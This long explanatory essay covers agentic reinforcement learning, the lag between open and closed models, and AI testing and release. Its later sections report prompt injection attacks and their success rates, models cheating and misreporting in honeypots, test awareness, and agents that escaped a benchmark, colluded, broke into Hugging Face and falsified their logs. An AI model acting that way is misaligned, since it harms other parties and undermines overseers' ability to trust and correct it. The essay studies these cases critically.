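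One objection is that a model with enough attempts can get the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would include the right answer about 63% of the time. In June 2025 Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed counting a correct answer as a success only if another model also judged its reasoning correct. On that measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME however many attempts both models had. Yue's team had anticipated the objection. They checked solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning among the base models' attempts. Luck therefore explains some of the result but probably not all of it.

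Nvidia researchers replied differently with a project called ProRL. They thought earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of task, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original model had failed every time. The gains were largest where the original model had been weak. In mathematics, where it was already strong, long training added much less to what it could solve, which is closer to Yue's finding.

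Pretraining data may explain part of the disagreement. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that V3's base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, which included many examples of reasoning. RL can elicit the reasoning learned from them. Records of people using tools are much rarer, so an agent has more to learn from its own attempts. This would fit the 2026 experiments with small agents, in which the trained models stayed ahead of the untrained ones.

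Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all fail is wasted, and a larger base model makes such groups less likely. Suppose a small model completes a hard task 1% of the time, and one with ten times the active parameters completes it 10% of the time. A group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of including a success with the small model and an 81% chance with the large one. Although each attempt costs about ten times as much with the large model, a useful group costs about 1.8 times as much once the wasted groups are counted. On easy tasks this advantage disappears, and the small model is cheaper.

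### Small models with large teachers

In the R1 paper, DeepSeek compared distillation with direct RL on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. One copy was trained with RL for more than 10,000 steps and scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. Another was trained only to imitate about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared, mostly with R1, and scored 72.6%. The second copy also scored higher on programming, 57.2% to 40.2%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the cheaper way to make a small model reason well, but that surpassing the best existing models would probably still require a stronger base and more RL.

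The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, the teacher that the small model learned to imitate. Distillation therefore helps followers much more than leaders. The comparison also tested mathematics and programming problems with a single answer, not long tasks with tools.

*MiMo* describes a partial counterexample, an earlier Xiaomi model with 7 billion parameters. After RL on mathematics and programming problems, the model outperformed larger ones. But Xiaomi had first pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens, about 3,600 per parameter. By the usual formula, that took about 10²⁴ operations, nearly a third as many as V3's pretraining. Such overtraining is worthwhile if the model then makes millions of attempts.

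In June 2025 Peter Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia argued that small models, which they defined as roughly those under 10 billion parameters, were the future of agents. Much of an agent's work consists of narrow, repetitive calls, such as filling in a form for a tool or summarising a page, which don't need a large model's general knowledge. They said a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much to run as one with 70 to 175 billion. After looking at three open-source agents, they estimated that small models could handle between 40% and 70% of the calls, but nobody had tested this by replacing the calls. A small model that picks the wrong file at an important step can also waste a large model's work on every later step.

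MiMo-V2.6-Pro is better evidence that training can make up for size, at least among large models. It scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, and beat Kimi K3. Xiaomi kept the price of the previous version, which suggests the new model is about the same size, so it probably has little more than a third of K3's parameters. MiMo also tied with xAI's new Grok 4.7, but cost $0.13 per task compared with Grok's $3.74. However, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, and no trillion-parameter open model in this comparison had yet reached that level through RL.

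### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent about four hours answering investors' questions online. An unofficial transcript began to circulate in July. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that Bloomberg had not verified it and DeepSeek had not confirmed it. People familiar with the matter told them that DeepSeek had suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports. That makes the transcript more likely to be broadly genuine, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular sentence or number is accurate.

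Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes the meeting's minutes, which the news service Yicai had seen. In the minutes, Liang attributes all the differences in talent, models and applications to computing power. DeepSeek believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies with about a twentieth of their computing power, and hoped to narrow the gap to three to six months. It had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

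Liang also said that the largest models now had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions in China. He said DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent all its new money on computing. The 800 billion figure is a competitor's estimate.

The cost of pretraining alone does not easily explain the claim about money. Training 800 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, as many as DeepSeek used for V4, would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. On H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, that is about 110 million chip-hours, or $220 million at $2 an hour. Buying the chips might cost ten times as much as renting them for one run, but that would still leave most of the roughly $7 billion DeepSeek had raised.

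RL would take much more computing power. If cost rises in proportion to active parameters, each of Xiaomi's attempts would cost about $51 with a model that size, and each training step about $1.3 million. A thousand steps would cost $1.3 billion. DeepSeek says V3.2 went through thousands of RL steps, though these may have been much smaller. DeepSeek would also have to pay for experiments and for running the finished model, and American export controls limit which chips it can buy. Liang may have had all of this in mind, but he was also asking investors for money, and a shortage of computing power is a good reason for them to provide it.

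People seem to have been as scarce as chips. In Momentum Asia's translation, Liang says that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and that at this stage solving AI "comes down to labelling data". High-quality labelling costs as much in China as in the United States. Liang says in one answer that DeepSeek can't afford to do as much of it as American companies, but in another that the bottleneck is time, because Chinese labs had worked on it seriously for only about six months. He expected them to largely solve the problem within a year.

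ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that DeepSeek tries to limit assigned work to half of employees' time and lets them choose their own research for the rest. This seems inconsistent with half the core researchers labelling data, unless labelling is most of their assigned work. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek needed them less than larger internet companies because it could get some "noncompliant chips", and that it bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese chip supply.

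Liang's path to artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level general reasoning) starts with chain-of-thought reasoning and agents, then moves to continual learning, then to self-improving AI, and finally to robots. In continual learning, a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its training ends. Liang thinks that today's agents are limited because they can't do this, and that nobody has yet found a method that works. He wants to solve it before building more general abilities by hand, which he calls labour-intensive and poor value for the effort.

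This order suits a company with few chips. Liang says research on continual learning needs ideas more than computing power, and compares it to a lucky dip that anyone at the company can join. For now, though, his top product priority is the coding agent, which requires the long rollouts and labelled data that DeepSeek finds expensive.

### Students, scarce chips and second-hand environments

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, visited most of China's leading labs in the spring of 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that students make up a large share of the people building the models. He says OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships, and interns at Google worry about being kept away from the real work. Lambert thinks students suit the job because it is largely careful, unglamorous improvements, and because they have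 no attachment to older methods. Over a few years the main task moved from scaling mixtures of experts to scaling RL and then to agents, and each change meant learning a great deal quickly.

Interconnected (2026), a blog by another member of the trip, gives a similar account. Most of the interns are doctoral students who stay for one or two years and have the same access to data, chips and internal systems as permanent staff. But both writers were guests and saw several of the labs within a day and a half. A commenter who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that rivalry between Chinese labs was real and that people had not shown it to a visitor.

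Every lab Lambert visited wanted more Nvidia chips for training and said the shortage limited its progress. Many labs had Huawei chips, which researchers praised for running finished models. A shortage of training chips hurts agentic RL in particular because a single attempt ties up hardware for so long.

Lambert's accounts of environments are harder to reconcile. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026), written in April before he published his notes on the trip, Lambert compares the trade in environments to chip factories. A few leading American labs pay "astronomical sums" for new environments and data, and the labs that follow, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. If so, a follower gets the same training material for much less by waiting a few months. Lambert thinks people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation overlook this.

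In China, however, researchers told him that local data suppliers were of poor quality and that it was often better to build environments themselves. Some spent a good part of their time doing so, and ByteDance and Alibaba had their own labelling teams. Liang's researchers were apparently doing similar work. The May account is closer to first-hand evidence. Both accounts could still be true of different labs, or of different environments at the same lab, but the discount market can't fully explain how Chinese labs keep up.

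Lambert had also heard that Anthropic and OpenAI paid more than $10 million for single environments and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. A lab that makes billions of dollars from coding agents can easily recover such costs. For a follower like Xiaomi, $10 million is more than twice the upper estimate given above for the cost of its RL runs.

Followers may also get less help from the market. Developers can collect coding tasks from GitHub, but the leading labs are now moving into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data is private and the tasks require experts. Lambert expects open models to struggle there, but he admits there is very little evidence yet, because nobody has good tests for this kind of work.

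### How far behind are the open models?

In December 2025, DeepSeek thought the gap between open and closed models was widening. It blamed inefficient attention, too little computation for post-training, and agents that performed poorly on unfamiliar tasks. Measurements from 2026 mostly don't show the gap growing.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days from the release of the first public closed model to reach each open model's score until the open model's parameters became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64, with no clear trend. The lag grows until the next release, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

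Open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's own index of ability. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six or seven months earlier.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that followers are getting faster. They divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. Open models took about 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months for o1-preview and 4.8 months for Claude Opus 4.5. On this account, a frontier lab moves ahead with a new method, and the other labs work out what it did and copy it in about half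 the time they needed in the previous era.

The halving depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the start of the agentic era. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it, which is faster than 8.5 months but not twice as fast. Matching the first model of an era also doesn't mean matching the current best one. Anthropic had moved on to a newer model by the time Kimi K2.6 caught up with Opus 4.5. Lambert describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

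### What a lag in months leaves out

A three-month lag matters more when the frontier is moving faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. Closed models double that length about every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model manages 12-hour tasks, the best open one manages tasks of about seven hours. If progress were twice as fast, the same lag would mean closed models could handle tasks about three times as long. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also finds that the open models' task length is doubling faster, every 3.9 months.

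The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build environments that resemble a public test and train on them. Even without cheating, this can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is for other work. In their own tests, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, but the SemiAnalysis staff preferred Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better products.

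All these comparisons use release dates, but closed labs may have had a model for months by then, as Raschka also warns. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume for the sake of argument, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Adding those 114 days to K3.1 Pro's 93-day gap would more than double it, though the true gap is probably smaller than that total because open developers also wait before they publish. The delay at closed labs may also partly explain why Liang's estimate of 12 to 18 months is so much longer than the others. He was also speaking before Kimi K3 came out, and presumably about DeepSeek alone.

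The lag of the best open model also doesn't show how many companies can keep up, because a company can drop out without changing the lag as long as another developer keeps pace. Liang told investors that China had too many companies building base models and that three or four would be left in real competition. Several are still competing for now, and Moonshot, Zhipu, Xiaomi and MiniMax each claimed the lead among open models at some point in 2026. These followers have a great deal of money, however, and the rising cost of each attempt will be hardest on the smaller ones.

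### What remains for universities

One training step of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost about $67,000, so a university group can't afford to repeat the run, but it can train small agents. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to plan trips using tools. A large DeepSeek model first attempted 5,000 tasks, and the small models were trained to imitate 1,198 successful trajectories. RL then made five passes through a set of 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts at each task per pass. The total of 40,000 attempts was fewer than Xiaomi made in two training steps, and the 7-billion-parameter model needed only 16 chips.

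These experiments are cheap enough to repeat with one setting changed at a time, which a company rarely does with a full-size model. But their results may not hold for much larger models. The experiments also depend on the big labs, because the small agents learned from DeepSeek's model and the researchers used the same model to convert the agents' travel plans into a form that a program could score.

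The more ambitious *QUEST* (2026), from Ohio State University, describes a family of agents that search for facts and write reports with citations. The largest has 35 billion parameters. Across eight benchmarks, it did better overall than other recent open agents and approached or beat some closed ones. The team trained it on artificial tasks and published the whole training recipe, including the RL stage. They used the state's supercomputer centre and had support from Amazon, Cisco and Intuit as well as public grants. A university can therefore still compete on a particular kind of task if it starts from a base model that someone else paid for.

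Universities can also test companies' claims about their methods. The pass@k dispute began with a university group that needed only public models and many attempts at each problem. But the people who could do this work are leaving academia. Students at the Chinese labs told Lambert that many of them had once considered academic careers but now planned to stay in industry.

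## How do the shifts make testing and release harder?

A chat model can do harm by explaining something dangerous or giving bad advice, but a person still has to act on what it writes, whereas an agent takes the action itself. If a chat model suggested fixing the double tax charge by deleting the shop's order history, the programmer would probably notice, but an agent with database access could delete the history and report that all tests pass.

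Making an agent more reliable doesn't remove this danger if it also becomes more capable, because its rare mistakes can then do more damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the company's best-aligned yet by essentially every measure, but warns that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, released in June, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Analysis of its internal activity indicated that the model registered these actions as transgressions while taking them.

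Labs also have to test agents earlier, because an agent can damage the lab's own systems before any customer uses it. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The public announcement came six weeks later.

### Instructions hidden in a web page

Agents read a lot of text that neither the user nor the developer wrote, such as web pages, emails and bug reports. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in such text, hoping the model will follow them. For example, an attacker might send the shop a bug report that includes an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger. The user's request and the bug report reach the model as one sequence of tokens, so the model has to learn in training which parts to obey.

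The success rate of these attacks depends heavily on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

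Repeated attempts make a prompt injection more likely to succeed. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against an earlier model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. These rates rise more slowly than they would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, which would give about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Attacks therefore seem to succeed easily in some situations and to keep failing in others however often someone tries.

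Newer models resist prompt injection much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results for Mythos Preview, reports that only one of 148 browser attacks succeeded without safeguards, compared with 80% for Opus 4.6. The Decoder, citing the Claude Opus 5 system card, reports that 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, and that none succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results on every prompt injection test, but also that the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

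Zero successes in 129 scenarios is impressive, but it is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers can also put the same text where many agents will read it. If 15 attempts are enough to redirect 2% of agents, an attacker who makes 15 attempts on each of 10,000 agents would redirect about 200. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that the problem may never be fully solved.

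### Measuring an agent

To test an agent, a lab has to run it through a complete task in a working environment. A single run is weak evidence because the same model may succeed once and fail the next time. If a model completes half of 100 separate tasks, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points in either direction. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 10,000 tasks. In the training of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an attempt cost $2.68 on average. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost about $27,000 for one model in one harness.

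Rare failures are more expensive to rule out. To be 95% confident that an agent does something destructive in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester has to check about 30,000 runs and find no destructive actions, which would cost about $80,000 at the same price per run. If customers started a million runs a day, an agent with a failure rate just below one in 10,000 could still do something destructive nearly 100 times a day.

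The result also depends on the harness. For example, discarding old tool calls raised MiMo-V2-Flash's search score by 13 points. Some models benefit more from a given harness than others, so a comparison can be unfair even when every model uses the same one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a file for keeping notes improved Fable 5's performance in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Fable 5 also finished the game *Pokémon FireRed* with a minimal harness that only showed it the screen, while earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools.

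A safety test with a poor harness or a small budget can miss an ability that users later discover. With Opus 4.6, a tester who allowed only one attempt would have greatly underestimated the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

Tests also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic was still reporting results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. By November peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, was using a task from version 4.0 and linking to an analysis that already called that version saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the test to tell them apart. A saturated test of a dangerous ability can only put a lower bound on that ability. Replacing the test means building new environments, which are already scarce and expensive.

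### When the model recognises the test

A safety test is useful only if the model behaves much the same way outside the test. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested evaluation awareness. Evidence of it may appear in the model's reasoning, or only in the network's internal activity.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post about the November system card for Mythos 5.2, gives the fullest recent figures on how often test awareness affects a model's behaviour. Anthropic used an AI investigator with access to the network's internals to examine transcripts of its automated behaviour tests, and a judge model to score them. The judge found that test awareness had influenced something Mythos 5.2 did in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

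However, cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The tests would understate the risk if awareness made the model more careful, but overstate it if the model treated a harmful action as harmless because nothing was real. The 43% figure shows that recognition affects the tests, but it can't be used to correct their results.

In a small experiment, peralice tried to measure the effect directly with a honeypot, an environment with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same sentence, Fable 5.1's rate changed little, from 57% to 53%. The change in Fable 5.2 is large, but the result comes from one environment and a couple of days' work. Telling the model about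 the test also may not have the same effect as the model working it out.

Fable 5.2 at first looked almost completely honest on a wider set of honeypots, and peralice suspected that the cases marked as cheating were grading errors. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It still cheated only about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on that benchmark, but a tester who read only Fable's explanations would have thought it even more honest than that.

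### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to attack software through one specified flaw. For these tests, it had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the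 attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, and many agents given impossible tasks looked for a way to pass anyway. This resembles reward hacking in training, except that hundreds of agents worked together and the victim was another company.

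The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They joined because they expected the information to help the group. They spent much of their effort trying to get around a check on how they had obtained their answers, which OpenAI had never implemented.

A benchmark with so many impossible tasks is also a poor measure of ability. A perfect agent that followed the rules would score only 60–70%, and a higher score would be evidence of cheating. OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, but it isn't always easy to tell in advance which ones they are.

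METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigation can't show whether agentic RL caused it. One OpenAI researcher suggested a partial explanation: the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, so a model's dangerous abilities can delay the tests meant to measure them.

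### Can agents check other agents?

METR worked with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, they would contain roughly a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them. METR gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computation that OpenAI provided free. The investigators say the work would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

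There is a good argument that agents make testing easier as well as harder, because a monitor can read every transcript, while a person can only sample a few. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the company's automated monitoring of its internal model use and of the models' behaviour during training and evaluation. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

But METR found its analysis agents often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent in the incident had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another agent to review the case, it replied that the first analysis agent might have made the behaviour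 sound too concerning.

METR's analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the analysis agents lying but could not rule it out. The records were not fully trustworthy either, because agents in at least 96 transcripts had falsified some of the record of their own tool calls, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test.

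AI help is most useful when a person can easily check the result, as when an agent finds a suspicious passage and a researcher reads it. It is less dependable for judging what an agent intended or confirming that nothing is left to find. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could not check all of it either.

### One model in two versions

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without making the model generally available. Anthropic had found that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Defenders could use this ability to repair software, but attackers could use it too. In April 2026, Anthropic therefore gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software, and only for security work, through a programme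 called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its models, did not require this restriction. Anthropic still considered catastrophic risks low, but it separately judged that releasing such a large improvement to everyone at once would help attackers too much.

Anthropic has not disclosed how much of the improvement came from a larger base model and how much from post-training. Either way, a broad jump in ability can bring dangers the developer did not aim for. In June, the company reported that its Mythos-class models had outperformed specialised protein models at one step in designing gene therapies, although it had not explicitly trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. A lab therefore has to test a much more capable model for more kinds of harm than it tested the previous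 one for.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers flag requests that involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts at distillation. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic said the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

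Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too cautious so that it could release the model sooner, and at first most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, outside participants in a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a method that would let a user work as if the safeguards did not exist, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began to keep all traffic to these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to detect attacks spread over many requests.

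These safeguards mainly address misuse by people and do much less to prevent reckless actions by the model itself. For example, sending a hacking request to Opus would not stop Fable from deleting the wrong database during an ordinary coding job. Anthropic expected Fable's alignment to be similar to Mythos 5's because they are the same model.

The release had other problems. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable's usefulness for AI research, but reversed the policy after a backlash that began within hours of the launch. On 12 June the company suspended access to both models after the US government issued an export control directive. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic had released updated versions by early September.

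OpenAI adopted a similar approach for its Astra model. In August it slowed the release because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it said it would soon release the model broadly but would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic also still uses two versions, and organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for the less restricted one, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

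### Models that stay inside the company

Some models never reach the public. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as calling it one of many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Labs therefore don't always withhold a model because they consider it too dangerous.

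By November, safety had also become a reason not to release models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said these models were far stronger than the public ones, and that the companies had found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

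An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of either company. Published evidence supports part of their account. In April Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low, but in its September system card for Opus 5.5 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, which is slightly worse. The sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. METR saw little sign of this in July, when the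 agents openly discussed their cheating in their reasoning even while trying to falsify records of their actions. But the November report was about newer models, which outsiders have not been able to test.

The Hugging Face incident supports Anthropic's point about internal use, since nearly all the agents involved were copies of a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Keeping a model inside the company prevents customers from misusing it, but the model still works with the lab's own code, computers and training data, where outsiders have little chance to notice what goes wrong. The companies also have a financial reason to release their models. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public in September, and some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

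## Is this a paradigm change, a continuation or a label?

Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, popularized the word "paradigm" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). In Kuhn's central sense, a paradigm is an achievement that a community of researchers takes as its model, as astronomers took Newton's account of the planets. Researchers learn from it which problems are worth working on, how to approach them and what counts as a solution. Most research, which Kuhn called normal science, then consists of solving the puzzles that the model supplies. In a revolution, the community adopts a new model, and some of its old problems and standards become irrelevant.

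The philosopher Margaret Masterman counted 21 senses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, but the central sense is definite enough to suggest four tests: whether the problems, the methods, the measures of success and the skills in demand have changed. The skills test is included because Kuhn observed that students enter a field by working through its model problems, so a new paradigm should change what newcomers have to learn. Kuhn was writing about natural science, where a new theory usually contradicts the old one. A company can start selling agents while still selling chat, so the tests rarely give a clear yes or no.

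### The four tests

The move to agents changed the problems developers face. They now have to work out which of several hundred steps contributed to a success, build training environments, and stop the model from following instructions in untrusted web pages. These problems hardly arise when a model only writes a single reply to a user.

The methods changed less. Pretraining is the same, and labs still use algorithms such as GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems. The environments and the infrastructure for long rollouts are new.

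The measures of success changed more clearly. The best-known ranking of chat models was Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two anonymous replies. Developers now put more emphasis on tests of finished work, such as SWE-bench Verified. But this change started before the labs announced it. SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, and reasoning models were already scored on correct answers rather than user preference.

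Labs now need people who can build environments and run tens of thousands of sandboxes. Agents have also changed how researchers spend the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over much of the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

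The return to very large base models meets these tests for a paradigm change much less well. Labs still want the lowest prediction error for their money, as they did with GPT-3. Mixtures of experts go back to 1991, and in 2017 Google researchers built one with up to 137 billion parameters into a language model. K3's method of balancing experts and the Muon optimizer are new, but they are better ways of doing what labs already did. Developers judge the results by the same loss curves and many of the same benchmarks. People who could keep thousands of chips working on one training run were already in demand in 2020. The work has become more expensive, but it is still normal science in Kuhn's sense.

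### Yao's "second half"

The serious arguments for a break are therefore about agents. In his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, written while he was at OpenAI, Yao argued that AI had reached half-time. In the first half, he argued, researchers won prestige by inventing methods, and the benchmarks used to test them mattered much less. He pointed out that the paper introducing the Transformer had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation benchmark it used had about 1,300.

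According to Yao, a general recipe then made most new methods unnecessary. RL needs an algorithm, an environment and some prior knowledge to start from. Researchers had concentrated on the algorithm for decades, but prior knowledge turned out to matter most, and it came from language pretraining, which had nothing to do with RL. OpenAI tried to train agents to use computers in 2016 and failed because the agents had almost no prior knowledge. A pretrained model that can reason before it acts already knows a lot about websites, software and what people use them for.

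If the recipe works on nearly everything, developing a method for one task is a poor use of effort. Yao suggested that such a method might improve results by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without being aimed at the task. Deciding what to measure is harder. AI had passed bar exams and won at Go, yet economic statistics had barely moved, and Yao blamed the way researchers test it. Their tests usually leave the agent to work alone, whereas an employee asks questions along the way. The tests also treat 500 tasks as unrelated and average the scores, so an agent starts afresh on each task, while a software engineer gets better at a company's code over months.

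Yao's account of testing has held up well, because environments, which are largely a way of scoring work, have become one of the scarcest things a lab can buy. His stronger claim, that evaluation would matter more than training, has not held up. Since April 2025, the labs have published many new training methods, including GSPO, MuonClip and multi-teacher distillation, and several of them determined whether a training run worked at all.

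The essay is also hard to use as evidence of a paradigm change, because it describes a recipe that everyone shares and applies to one problem after another, which is what Kuhn called normal science. If Yao was right, the revolution had already happened by the time he wrote, when reasoning models combined pretraining and RL, and the field has since been using that recipe to build agents.

### Silver and Sutton's "era of experience"

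David Silver, who led work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, made a more radical argument the same month in "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They divided recent AI into three eras: simulation, when programs such as AlphaGo learned inside games; human data, when models learned from what people had written; and experience, which was just beginning. They argued that labs had used up most of the high-quality text and that imitating people can't produce knowledge that people don't have. An agent that learns from the results of its actions can, in their view, generate more data as it improves. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated 100 million more by practising with a proof checker.

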